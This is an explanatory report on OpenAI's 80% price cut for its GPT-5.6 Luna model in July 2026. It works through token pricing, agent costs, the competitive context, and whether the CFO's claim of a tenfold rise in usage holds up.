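# OpenAI's 80% price cut on the Luna model and the tenfold rise in usage

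## What Luna is and how AI models are priced

GPT-5.6 Luna is a language model that OpenAI released in July 2026 as the smallest and cheapest of a family of three. OpenAI cut its price by 80% on 30 July, three weeks after the release. In early September the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the cut had helped drive a roughly tenfold rise in usage.

Interpreting a claim like that requires knowing what Luna's customers buy, in what units, and what they could buy instead.

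### Tokens and the bill

Language models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that are often only part of a word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The ratio differs in other languages, and two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

Most people know OpenAI's models through ChatGPT, where they pay a monthly subscription or nothing. A company that wants a model inside its own product normally uses the API (application programming interface). The company's software sends a request to OpenAI's servers, the servers send text back, and OpenAI bills for the tokens sent each way. Developers quote these prices per million tokens. The input price covers whatever the customer sends, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. The output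 price covers whatever the model writes, including the hidden "reasoning" tokens that many current models use to work through a problem before they answer.

Suppose a customer sends Luna a 3,000-word document (about 4,000 tokens) and gets back a 300-word summary (about 400 tokens). At launch, Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, so the job would have cost 0.4 cents for input and 0.24 cents for output, or 0.64 cents in total. If the model first wrote 1,600 reasoning tokens, the output cost would have risen to 1.2 cents and the total to 1.6 cents, two and a half times as much for the same summary (own calculation).

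Output costs more than input because generating it uses the chip less efficiently. *The Cost of Context* (2026) divides the work into two phases. In the first, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units fully busy, and stores the intermediate results in memory. In the second, it writes the answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it, so a thousand output tokens need roughly a thousand passes through the model. On each pass, the chip has to load the model's parameters and the stored results again, and it spends most of its time moving data instead of calculating.

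*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) reports that commercial providers typically charge five to six times as much for output as for input, and it gives the same reason. The multiple is still a commercial choice, since a company that runs a model on its own machines pays no separate price for output. It pays for machine time, although long answers take more of it.

The third price is for cached input. When two requests begin with exactly the same text, OpenAI can keep the intermediate results from the first and reuse them for the second. OpenAI's caching guide gives the terms for GPT-5.6. The shared opening must be at least 1,024 tokens long, and the customer pays 1.25 times the input price to store it on the first request, then a tenth of the input price to read it on each later request. For ten requests that share an opening, the customer therefore pays 1.25 + (9 × 0.1) = 2.15 times the price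 of processing it once, instead of 10 times without caching.

### Sol, Terra and Luna

The three models of the GPT-5.6 family are named after the Latin words for the sun, the earth and the moon, in descending order of size. OpenAI first made them available to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, in a limited preview through the API and its coding agent, Codex. The US government had asked for the restricted start, and OpenAI had told it who the partners were. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but objected to its becoming the normal procedure. OpenAI released the models generally on 9 July, at the prices it had already announced for the preview.

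| Model | Intended for | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | The hardest work | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| Terra | Everyday work | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15.00 |
| Luna | High-volume work where cost matters most | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 |

*Launch prices in US dollars per million tokens.*

The general public could buy Luna at its launch price for exactly three weeks, which is a short baseline for any before-and-after comparison.

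Every Luna price in the table is a fifth of the Sol price. On 29 July, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) described Luna as costing 80% less than Sol. This is easy to confuse with the price cut OpenAI announced the next day, which made Luna 80% cheaper than it had been before.

Luna is slightly worse than the larger Sol and Terra models at coding, but much worse at finding a particular item in a very long text. In OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), Sol scores 80 on an independent index of coding agents, Terra 77.4 and Luna 74.6. Luna accepts up to 922,000 input tokens in one request, but on a test that hides eight similar items in a text of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and asks for a particular one, it scored 41.3%, against 91.5% for Sol and 89.6% for Terra. This weakness won't affect a customer who sorts support tickets, but it will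 affect one who wants answers from a whole archive in a single request.

The same announcement lists only Sol for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Developers can use Luna through the API, and paying subscribers can pick it in Codex or in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, unless they are on Go, a cheaper paid plan. Go and free users get Terra in those two products. Luna usage therefore comes mostly from software and agents, and is a poor measure of how many people chat with ChatGPT.

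It is somewhat unclear which model Luna replaced. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 families had small models called "mini" and "nano", and OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-5.6 Luna*, places Luna roughly at the nano level. The older GPT-5.4 nano costs $0.20 for input and $1.25 for output. A customer who moved from nano to Luna in early July would have paid about five times as much per token, though for a much newer model. The 80% cut at the end of the month brought Luna down to about nano's price, so it looks more like a return to what OpenAI had been charging for its smallest models than a move to an untested price.

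OpenAI uses the three names for lasting tiers and the number for the generation, so there can be more than one Luna. By September 2026, OpenAI was listing a successor, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. In this report, "Luna" alone means the GPT-5.6 model.

### Why agents make a small model's price matter

Even at 0.64 cents for a summary, Luna's price matters because of agents. These are programs in which a model works through a job in many steps, calling tools such as a file editor or a web search, reading the results and choosing the next step. Each step is a new request to the model, and the agent resends the whole history every time so that the model has the context.

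Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects cost in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They had eight models attempt 500 software-repair tasks, four times each, and found that an average task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. Most of the cost came from input, even with caching. The multiple of 1,200 may not apply to Luna, because the study covered only coding tasks and used models that are now old, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the same mechanism should apply to any agent that resends its history.

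The growth is easy to reproduce. OpenAI uses a job of 30 model requests as a hypothetical example. Suppose each request adds 2,000 tokens to the history and the model writes 500 tokens each time. The first request sends 2,000 tokens and the thirtieth sends 60,000. Together they send

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 930,000 input tokens,

although only 60,000 of those tokens were ever new. Double the number of requests and the input roughly quadruples, to 3.66 million.

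With perfect caching at launch prices, the 30-request job costs $1.26 on Sol and 25 cents on Luna. Without caching, it costs $5.10 and $1.02 (own calculation; the cached version stores each new token once at 1.25 times the input price and rereads it at 0.1 times that price). With caching, Luna saves only about a dollar per job, but a company that runs 100,000 such jobs a month would pay about $126,000 on Sol and $25,000 on Luna.

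OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the post that announced the cut, suggests splitting a coding job between the two models. Under this split, Sol resolves the uncertainties and draws up the plan, then Luna makes the well-specified changes, writes and runs the tests, and evaluates the results. If planning accounts for a fifth of the $1.26 above, Sol's share costs 25 cents. The remaining work, which would cost about a dollar on Sol, costs 20 cents on Luna, so the whole job costs about 45 cents.

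That sum is right only if Luna needs as many tokens as Sol for the same steps, which isn't certain. A weaker model may repeat steps without making progress. On identical tasks, Bai and colleagues found that two of their models used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. Buyers ultimately care about the cost per task, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, so a model with a low token price can still have a high cost per task.

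When Luna gets cheaper, customers who split jobs among models can run more jobs, and they can also give Luna steps that used to go to Sol or a competitor's model. Both increase Luna usage, but only the first is new work. This is one reason to expect demand for a single small model to respond more strongly to its price than demand for AI as a whole does to AI prices overall.

### Open-weight models and gateways

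OpenAI does not publish Luna's weights, the parameters the model learned in training, so it controls who may sell access to Luna and at what price. Some other developers publish the weights of their models. Well-known examples of these open-weight models are DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, both Chinese. Any company with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, and several usually do. Because these hosts all sell the same model, the others can undercut any host that charges far more than the model costs to run.

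The same open model is not fully interchangeable between hosts. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models across competing hosts. The more expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not reliably predict answer quality or whether the service was available. One host's version of a model performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. An earlier survey, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), found that list prices were fairly close in late 2025, while speed and the amount of text a host would accept varied more. A buyer who compares Luna with an open-weight model on price alone therefore overlooks differences in service, though these may not be enough to justify a closed model that costs several times as much. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (Axios, 2026) reported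 that by late July, cheaper Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and its rival Anthropic to show that their models were worth the extra money.

Switching between models is easy, and easier still through a gateway, a service that passes customers' requests on to many developers' models. Customers write software for one interface and can switch models by changing little more than a name in the code. OpenRouter, a prominent gateway, sends requests for Luna to OpenAI or to the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, and tries the next host if one fails. It also publishes how many tokens each model handles. Developers seldom publish such figures, so a gateway's counts are one of the few ways for outsiders to gauge demand, although they cover only that gateway's customers.

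*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic did expensive work and were still heavily used, while open-weight models did cheap, high-volume work. The study predates Luna, a closed model built for cheap, high-volume work.

Gateways also show the difference between the list price, which the developer publishes, and the effective price, which customers pay after caching and discounts. OpenRouter's customers paid about 5% less than the list price for input on the route that carried 92% of Luna's tokens, and 40% less on another. They paid the full list price for output on both. Customers can also choose a "Flex" service at half the list price or a "Fast" one at double, so one company can pay four times the rate another pays for the same model on the same day.

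## The price cut of 30 July 2026

On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut all of Luna's list prices by 80%. It cut Terra's prices by 20% and left Sol's unchanged. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the old and new prices.

| Model | Input, old | Input, new | Cached input, old | Cached input, new | Output, old | Output, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
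| Luna | $1.00 | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.02 | $6.00 | $1.20 |
| Terra | $2.50 | $2.00 | $0.25 | $0.20 | $15.00 | $12.00 |
| Sol | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $30.00 |

*API list prices in US dollars per million tokens.*

Luna's input, cached input and output prices each fell by 80%, so a customer's bill for the same usage also fell by 80%, regardless of the mix of the three. The charge for storing text in the cache fell by the same proportion, from $1.25 per million tokens to $0.25. OpenAI charges more for requests with very long inputs, but even Luna's new long-input rates, $0.40 per million tokens for input and $1.80 for output, are well below the early July rates for short requests.

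OpenAI left Sol's standard price unchanged and added a Fast mode, which runs the model up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the standard price, with the same quality of answers. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* gives the Fast price as $10 for input and $60 for output, and describes it as a price increase for OpenAI's top model. That seems wrong, or at least misleading, because Fast mode is optional and replaced an earlier option called Priority Processing.

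Three weeks later, on 21 August, OpenAI also lowered Sol's price, to $4 for input and $20 for output, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI promised to keep this promotional price until at least 21 November. A comparison of Luna's usage in July with its usage in early September therefore spans two price changes, and the second would have made Luna slightly less attractive relative to Sol.

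### One monthly bill

Take a company that sends Luna 800 million tokens a month and gets 200 million back, with no caching. Its bill before and after the cut would be (own calculation):

Before: 800 × $1.00 + 200 × $6.00 = $800 + $1,200 = $2,000

After: 800 × $0.20 + 200 × $1.20 = $160 + $240 = $400

The same work on Terra would have cost $5,000 before the cut and $4,000 after it. On Sol it would have cost $10,000 both times. So Terra went from two and a half times the price of Luna to ten times, even though Terra had also become cheaper. A company that had been paying for Terra because it was a little better than Luna now had a much stronger reason to check whether Luna was good enough.

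OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June that the company's heaviest user went through about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). If all of those tokens had gone through Luna in the same four-to-one mix, the price cut would have lowered the monthly bill from $200,000 to $40,000.

For a company with the $2,000 bill, saving $1,600 a month is welcome but probably not very important. The cut may matter more for work that the company had never tried because the volume made it too expensive. In its announcement, OpenAI gave large-scale document analysis and the classification of customer interactions as examples. Sorting 10 million customer messages a month, each with 500 tokens of input and 20 of output, would have cost $6,200 a month at early July prices and $1,240 at August prices (own calculation, with no reasoning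 tokens).

### Subscribers and Amazon's customers

OpenAI kept ChatGPT subscription prices and usage allowances the same, but reduced the number of credits that Luna and Terra use in Codex and ChatGPT Work. Credits are OpenAI's unit for measuring this usage, and business customers can buy more when their allowance runs out. Go subscribers can't choose Luna, so they gained nothing from its price cut.

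In a version of its Codex rate card from later in 2026, OpenAI charges business customers 5 credits per million input tokens and 30 per million output tokens for Luna, and 50 and 300 for Terra. Both models' rates equal 25 credits per dollar of list price. If OpenAI used the same conversion before the cut, Luna would have cost 25 and 150 credits, and 1,000 credits would have bought about 6.7 million output tokens. At the new rate, they buy about 33 million (own calculation).

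Luna's usage is harder to interpret because API customers and subscribers pay differently. After the 80% price cut, an API customer who sends Luna five times as many tokens as before pays OpenAI about the same amount. A subscriber who does the same within a fixed allowance pays nothing extra. Both add equally to the number of tokens Luna handles.

On the day of the cut, OpenAI also moved a feature called Auto-review from the older GPT-5.4 to Luna, according to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*. When people let an agent work without asking permission at each step, Auto-review uses a second model to check what the agent is about to do and block many high-risk actions. OpenAI expected the feature to cost about a tenth as much after the switch. According to the rate card, these checks are free for people signed in with a ChatGPT account and don't count towards their limits.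 So from 30 July, some of Luna's usage came from checks that OpenAI had switched to Luna by default, and those users hadn't chosen the switch or paid for the checks.

The rate card also shows that by the time OpenAI published that version, it had withdrawn GPT-5.4 mini from Codex for people who sign in with ChatGPT and was telling them to use Luna instead.

Companies that buy Luna through Amazon got the same cut as OpenAI's direct customers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several developers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (AWS, 2026) reports that AWS cut its on-demand prices for Luna by 80% and for Terra by 20%, effective the same day. Customers got the new prices without changing anything. Because the percentages matched OpenAI's, the cut gave customers no new reason to move their Luna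 traffic between Amazon and OpenAI.

### A cut after three weeks

OpenAI had cut a model's price by 80% before. On 10 June 2025, it lowered the price of o3, then one of its leading reasoning models, from $10 to $2 for input and from $40 to $8 for output (Willison, 2025). It gave a similar explanation for that cut. In *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), a post on its developer forum, OpenAI said it had optimized the software that served o3 and that the model was exactly the same.

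The timing was more unusual. Axios noted that price cuts often come months after a launch, whereas Luna's came after three weeks. The version of o3 that OpenAI repriced dates from 16 April 2025, about eight weeks before its cut. Luna's old price lasted less than five weeks even counting from 26 June, when OpenAI first published it for the limited preview.

The short interval between the launch and the price cut suggests that OpenAI either learned something in July that it hadn't known in June, or had set the launch price too high and corrected it. The second explanation has some support, since the cut brought Luna back to about the price of GPT-5.4 nano. OpenAI has not said that the original price was a mistake.

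The short interval also meant that few customers could have built much around the old price. A company that takes two months to test and approve a new model would still have been testing Luna when it got cheaper. Some of the growth after 30 July would probably have happened even at the old prices of $1 and $6, because the model was new.

On the day of the cut, Willison (2026) moved a demonstration site from one of Google's cheap Gemini models to Luna, which had become the cheaper of the two.

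### The reasons OpenAI gave

In its announcement, OpenAI attributed the cut mainly to efficiency gains, which it said it was passing on to customers. It said that better routing of requests kept its hardware busy, improved software generated tokens with less computing, and agents repeated less of the work they had already finished. The day before, it had described how Sol helped with some of this engineering.

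The savings OpenAI published explain Terra's price cut better than Luna's. OpenAI reported a 20% reduction in serving costs and a gain of more than 15% in the efficiency of generating tokens. These are roughly the size of Terra's 20% cut but much smaller than Luna's 80%. If OpenAI had only been passing on savings shared by the whole model family, all three models' prices would probably have fallen by similar amounts, but the third model's price did not fall at all. Luna may have had savings of its own that OpenAI did not publish. Otherwise, the size of its cut was a commercial decision that the engineering made easier.

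The other reason OpenAI gave was abundance. The announcement linked cheaper AI to the company's mission of making sure artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, made the business case the next day in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). When AI gets cheaper, Friar wrote, more work becomes worth giving to it. The extra use brings in revenue and shows OpenAI where demand is growing. OpenAI can then invest in research and data centers, which makes the next models better and cheaper to run, and the cycle starts again.

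The weak point is the step from more usage to more revenue. Usage almost always rises when a price falls, but revenue rises only if the extra usage more than offsets the lower price. After an 80% cut, API customers must buy more than five times as many tokens, in the same mix, before OpenAI's revenue from them rises. Friar's post gives a reason to hope that the cut would work, but no forecast of usage growth that anyone could check.

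Friar also argued that customers should judge a model by what a successful result costs, including retries, mistakes and human supervision. An 80% cut in the token price therefore gives customers a strong reason to use Luna for jobs it already does well, but a much weaker one for jobs where somebody has to check and redo its work.

### The reasons reporters gave

OpenAI's announcement compares Luna's cost with that of Fable 5, a model from its rival Anthropic, but neither the announcement nor Friar's post gives competition as a reason for the cut. Reporters emphasized competition. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) described American developers as fighting cheaper Chinese rivals for customers who were increasingly worried about cost. It cited GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as nearly matching the American models at a lower price.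 Axios also pointed to Chinese open-weight models and said customers had lately seemed much more interested in price.

These were inferences from market conditions, and some outlets marked them as such. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reported OpenAI's explanation and then added that price pressure, especially from Chinese providers, "likely played a role too." None of these reports quotes anyone at OpenAI attributing the cut to a Chinese model.

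The evidence that customers were worried about cost is stronger, because some of it comes from OpenAI. In early June, Axios reported that Altman said customers never used to bring up cost, but it was now "all of a sudden a huge issue." It had become their second most common concern, after making AI workflows simpler. Quartz (2026) gave the example of Uber, which used up its annual AI budget in four months and then introduced spending tiers for some tools.

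Customers were complaining about cost even though token prices were falling. Reuters explained that the cost of finishing a task was rising as AI companies moved customers from flat subscriptions to charges based on use. Bills were becoming larger and harder to predict. A lower token price helps reduce the bill but does little to make it predictable, since customers still can't easily tell how many tokens an agent will need.

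OpenAI had also been considering price cuts before July. On 10 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was considering drastic cuts to win customers from Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, as Christy noted in *OpenAI considers drastic price cuts, anticipating war for users with Anthropic* (2026). The next day, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) gave a more defensive version, in which OpenAI might lower its token prices if Anthropic did. Bloomberg's sources said the discussions were at an early stage and OpenAI had not made a decision.

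If these reports are right, OpenAI was considering lower prices about seven weeks before it published its efficiency results, and was thinking about Anthropic at the time. That makes it hard to believe that efficiency was the only reason for the cut. But the reports came before the GPT-5.6 preview and did not mention Luna, which OpenAI launched two weeks later at $1 and $6. They are stronger evidence that OpenAI wanted room to compete on price than that it had already planned this cut.

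The pressure continued after July. In mid-August, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that rising bills were leading companies to limit their use of AI and look for cheaper models, which was helping the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek win customers from Silicon Valley to Europe.

When OpenAI cut its prices, both it and Anthropic had confidentially filed for stock market listings, Quartz reported, and were under pressure to show that their businesses could last. Analysts cited by Reuters thought lower prices could increase use of both companies' models but strain their finances before the listings.

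## What Friar said and what the tenfold figure measures

Friar gave the tenfold figure in San Francisco, at a Goldman Sachs conference where technology executives speak to investors. In *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*, Hu (2026) reported for Reuters that Friar said OpenAI had recently cut Luna's price by 80%, "helping drive a roughly 10-fold increase in usage."

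Those words are Hu's paraphrase, so it's unclear whether the cautious "helping drive" was Friar's phrase or the reporter's. Either way, it is a weaker claim than that the price cut caused the whole rise. Hu directly quotes only one remark about Luna, Friar's claim that it is cheaper to deploy through a cloud service than GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. CNBC also covered the talk, but 杨's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, a Chinese summary of that coverage, gives only Friar's revenue figures and doesn't mention Luna.

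Friar was speaking to investors while OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. A company in that position would naturally pick the measure and starting point that looked best, though that is no reason to think the figure is false.

### The day and the reason

Friar almost certainly spoke on Tuesday, 8 September 2026, 40 days after the price cut. Hu's report carries that date but says Friar spoke on Monday. The registration page for Goldman Sachs' *Communacopia + Technology Conference* gives the dates as 8 to 11 September, with sessions starting at about 7:30 on Tuesday morning, and the Monday was Labor Day, a US public holiday. 界面's *OpenAI拟拓展芯片设计等垂直行业，并下调部分模型价格* (2026) dates the talk to 7 September, but it repeats many of Hu's details a day later and probably just converted "Monday" into a date.

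In Hu's account, Friar did not say that OpenAI cut the price to stay ahead of rivals. Hu wrote, as background not attributed to Friar, that OpenAI's aggressive pricing reflected competition from Chinese open-weight models and from Anthropic. 界面 then reported this as something Friar had said. The comparison with GLM-5.3 comes closer to such a statement, but it is a reason for customers to choose Luna, not OpenAI's reason for cutting the price.

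Friar came closer to giving a motive at a shareholder meeting on 14 August. Friar said enterprise customers had moved from "tokenmaxxing" (running up AI use without much regard for results) to "focusing on cost per unit of intelligence," and then pointed to the recent price cuts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Five days later, Thibault Sottiaux, who heads OpenAI's core products, attributed the cuts to efficiency. These explanations are compatible with a competitive motive, since customers who watch their costs can also switch to a cheaper rival.

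### What "usage" could mean

Hu's report gives no unit, starting date or period for the tenfold rise. It also does not make clear whether conversations in ChatGPT count.

OpenAI measures usage in several ways. Earlier in 2026, it reported that its API was processing more than 15 billion tokens per minute and that Codex had 3 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares companies by output tokens per active user. The best guess is that the tenfold figure for Luna measures tokens, because OpenAI bills for them and already reports API traffic in them.

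The measured increase in usage can depend heavily on the unit. For example, a company might use Luna in July to sort a million customer messages, each with 500 tokens of input and 20 of output. In August it sorts the same number of messages and also runs 5,000 agent jobs. Each job makes 30 requests and uses 945,000 tokens, as in the earlier example.

| Measure | July | August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
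| Tokens | 520 million | 5.245 billion | About 10 times |
| Requests | 1 million | 1.15 million | Up 15% |
| Customers | 1 | 1 | None |
| Bill | $620 | $376 | Down 39% |

*Own calculation at list prices, with perfect caching for the agent jobs.*

This company used ten times as many tokens but made hardly any more requests, and OpenAI earned less from it. Most of the extra tokens were cheap rereads of text the agent had already sent. Real customers will differ, but the example shows how token usage can rise tenfold without a tenfold increase in work or any increase in revenue.

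The starting date matters because Luna was new when OpenAI cut its price. Suppose usage tripled between the general release on 9 July and the day before the cut, and by September was ten times its first-day level. OpenAI could then truthfully report a tenfold rise since release, but usage would have grown only about 3.3 times since the cut. Friar linked the rise to the cut, so a baseline in late July seems more likely. A baseline from the limited preview would be nearly meaningless, since only a small group of partners could use Luna then.

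The period over which usage was measured is a smaller problem. A single busy day in September could give a higher multiple than a whole week. Comparing total usage before and after the cut would be more misleading, because Luna was on general sale for 21 days at the old price, while 40 days passed between the cut and the talk. The total would have almost doubled even if daily usage hadn't changed. A finance chief probably wouldn't make that comparison, but Hu's wording doesn't rule it out.

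### Other reasons for Luna's usage to rise

Several other changes could have raised Luna's usage between July and early September. Some followed from the price cut and others didn't.

| Change | Measures it would raise most | Result of the price cut? |
|---|---|---|
| Luna was a new model | Customers, requests and tokens | No |
| Gateway discounts | Requests and tokens through gateways | No |
| Luna became the default in free ChatGPT | People and requests, then tokens | Not directly |
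| Subscribers' credits went further | Requests and tokens | Yes |
| Replit built a free mode on Luna | Requests and tokens | Largely |

Luna's newness is the hardest of these to correct for. The 40 days after the cut were only the fourth to ninth weeks of its general release, so usage would probably have grown some even at the old price.

The products that offered Luna were also growing. At a staff meeting on 19 August, Friar showed a slide with 20 million weekly users for OpenAI's coding and work products, according to 龙's *业绩暴雷后紧急“灭火”，OpenAI CFO全员会表态*. By the Goldman Sachs talk, Friar was citing 25 million Codex users. The two counts may not cover the same products, but both are far above the 3 million weekly Codex users from earlier in the year. Every new Codex subscriber who could choose Luna could add to Luna usage, whatever its API price.

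Gateway discounts may have added a little more, but they would mainly affect a gateway's own counts.

#### Free ChatGPT users

A change OpenAI made a week after the price cut could distort the tenfold figure more than any other. On 6 August, OpenAI made Luna the default model for free ChatGPT users, replacing GPT-5.5 Instant, and gave them unlimited text chat (吕, 2026, *DeepSeek调用量达OpenAI三倍，打折无效后OpenAI选择免费*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). From then on, Luna usage could include a great deal of ordinary chat.

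In mid-August, OpenAI (2026) said its products had more than one billion weekly users. TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that when OpenAI had 900 million weekly users, only about 50 million had a paid subscription. Roughly 900 million free users therefore seems a reasonable guess for August.

With that many people, a tenfold rise looks too small if Friar was counting individual users and including free ChatGPT. Before 6 August, people using OpenAI's own products could choose Luna only in Codex and ChatGPT Work. Even if all 20 million weekly users of those products had been using Luna, adding 900 million more would have multiplied the number by 46. So if Friar's figure includes free chat, it probably measures tokens or requests, unless OpenAI moved free users to Luna very slowly.

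Free chat's effect on Luna's token count could be anything from modest to very large, depending on how many tokens Luna was already handling. Suppose 900 million people send ten messages a week, and each message uses 1,000 tokens including the reply, for a total of 9 trillion tokens a week. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's whole API handled 15 billion tokens per minute, or about 150 trillion a week. If Luna's share in July was 1% of that total, free chat alone would have multiplied Luna's tokens by seven. If its share was 10%, the increase would have been only 1.6 times (own calculation; the message counts and shares are assumptions).

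The price cut can't have attracted free users, since they don't pay for tokens. But the cut and the free access may be connected. If Luna had become much cheaper to run, OpenAI could afford both to lower the API price and to give the model to free users. 吕 suggests instead that OpenAI turned to free access because the price cut had failed to stop developers moving to Chinese models, but one week seems too short to judge whether it had failed.

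Friar seems to have meant only usage by customers who pay for Luna, because the remark was about a price cut and came with a cost comparison for companies deploying models. If so, the ChatGPT change is irrelevant to the tenfold figure. But if OpenAI counted every token that Luna processed, free chat could account for much of the rise.

#### Subscribers and Replit

The price cut did reach paying subscribers, through credits. Cheaper credits would raise tokens and requests much more than they would raise the number of subscribers. Auto-review's switch to Luna would also raise tokens and requests, and might raise a count of Luna users.

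Replit is the clearest example of a customer using Luna more because of the price cut. The company sells a tool for "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and a model writes it. On 19 August, Replit introduced Free Mode, which runs only on Luna, and made it the default for subscribers paying $20 or $100 a month. They can chat, work out ideas or run simple tasks without using their limited budgets for other models. When a task needs a stronger model, Replit's agent sends the task to one and then returns to Luna.

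Michele Catasta, Replit's president, said the 80% price cut had made Free Mode possible (Forlini, 2026, *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'*). This is much better evidence of cause than the fact that usage rose after the cut.

Replit adds at most one to a count of API customers, though, however many people use Free Mode. It had worked with OpenAI since GPT-3, so it wasn't a new customer for the company as a whole. Some of the tasks that went to Luna from 19 August would previously have gone to other models, perhaps including OpenAI's own, so not all of this growth was new work.

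These influences multiply, so even fairly small ones matter. If Luna's usage would have doubled anyway because it was new, and changes unrelated to price raised it by another half, usage would have tripled without the price cut. The cut would then account for a factor of about 3.3, not ten (own calculation).

### The 32% rise in enterprise revenue

In the same talk, Friar said that OpenAI's enterprise revenue had risen 32% from June to July, and its overall annualized revenue 20%. Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. Because of the dates, the 32% rise and the tenfold rise in usage cannot be taken together as evidence that the price cut quickly increased revenue.

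OpenAI cut the price on 30 July, so only two days of the month remained. Suppose Luna had been bringing in 5% of enterprise revenue, and its usage had risen tenfold overnight. At a fifth of the old price, its daily revenue would have doubled. Two days of that would have added

5% × 2/31 = 0.3%

to enterprise revenue for July (own calculation). Without such a jump in usage, the cut would have reduced July's revenue slightly.

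On 29 July, before the cut, Friar told employees that annualized recurring revenue in July had already exceeded the total for the second quarter, Quartz (2026) reported, citing CNBC. Friar and OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, credited the growth to the GPT-5.6 models, ChatGPT Work and Codex. New products explain July's growth much better than the price cut, which applied for only two days of the month.

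The 32% figure also predates September, since Friar had used it at the August shareholder meeting. IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026) describes the accompanying 20% as growth in consumer revenue, which conflicts with Hu's account. If enterprise and consumer revenue were about equal in June, 20% overall growth would mean that consumer revenue grew by only 8%, while 20% consumer growth would mean that the total grew by 26% (own calculation). Hu, The Next Web and 杨 all give 20% as the overall figure, so that is probably correct.

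Later figures do cover weeks when the new price applied.

| Date of report or remarks | Period | Total revenue | Enterprise revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August | Third quarter to date | Up 35%, annualized | Up 50%, annualized |
| 29 September | Since July | Annualized rate near $70 billion | More than doubled |
| 10 November | Third quarter against second | Up nearly 50%, to $10 billion | Doubled |

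An early effect of the price cut is most likely to appear in the August figures, which Friar showed to staff. Excluding July's growth, total revenue rose about 12.5% and enterprise revenue about 13.6% in the part of August they cover. If the figures run up to the day of the meeting, those rises equal monthly rates of about 21% and 23% (own calculation). Compared with July, total revenue was therefore growing about as fast and enterprise revenue somewhat more slowly. The figures show no surge after the cut, but usage of a model as cheap as Luna could grow very quickly without having much effect on either total.

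The autumn figures are harder to use. In the Axios report *Scoop*, Mills (2026) relied on unnamed sources for the rate of nearly $70 billion. In November, Friar put annualized revenue at about $50 billion, according to 21世纪经济报道's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). The two figures may be based on different definitions, but Friar's has a named source and fits better with $10 billion in revenue for the quarter. By either account, enterprise revenue clearly grew very fast after July, but neither shows how much of it came from Luna.

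## How strongly demand for Luna responded to price

OpenAI doesn't publish Luna's revenue, so usage figures are the best guide to how customers responded to the cut. Economists measure this kind of response with the price elasticity of demand. In its simplest form, elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in the price. If a café cuts the price of coffee by 10% and sells 20% more cups, the elasticity is 2. (Strictly, it is −2, because quantity and price move in opposite directions, but economists often drop the minus sign.)

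A price cut raises total spending when the elasticity is above 1. Below 1, the extra sales don't make up for the lower price.

### Why simple percentages mislead

Calculating elasticity from simple percentages works well enough for a 10% price change, but not for one as large as Luna's. In Friar's figures, the price fell by 80% and usage rose by 900%, which gives an elasticity of 11.25. If OpenAI restored the old price and usage returned to its old level, the price would rise by 400% and usage would fall by 90%, which gives an elasticity of 0.225. The first result implies that customers are extremely sensitive to price and the second that they are almost indifferent to it, even though both compare the same two prices and levels of usage.

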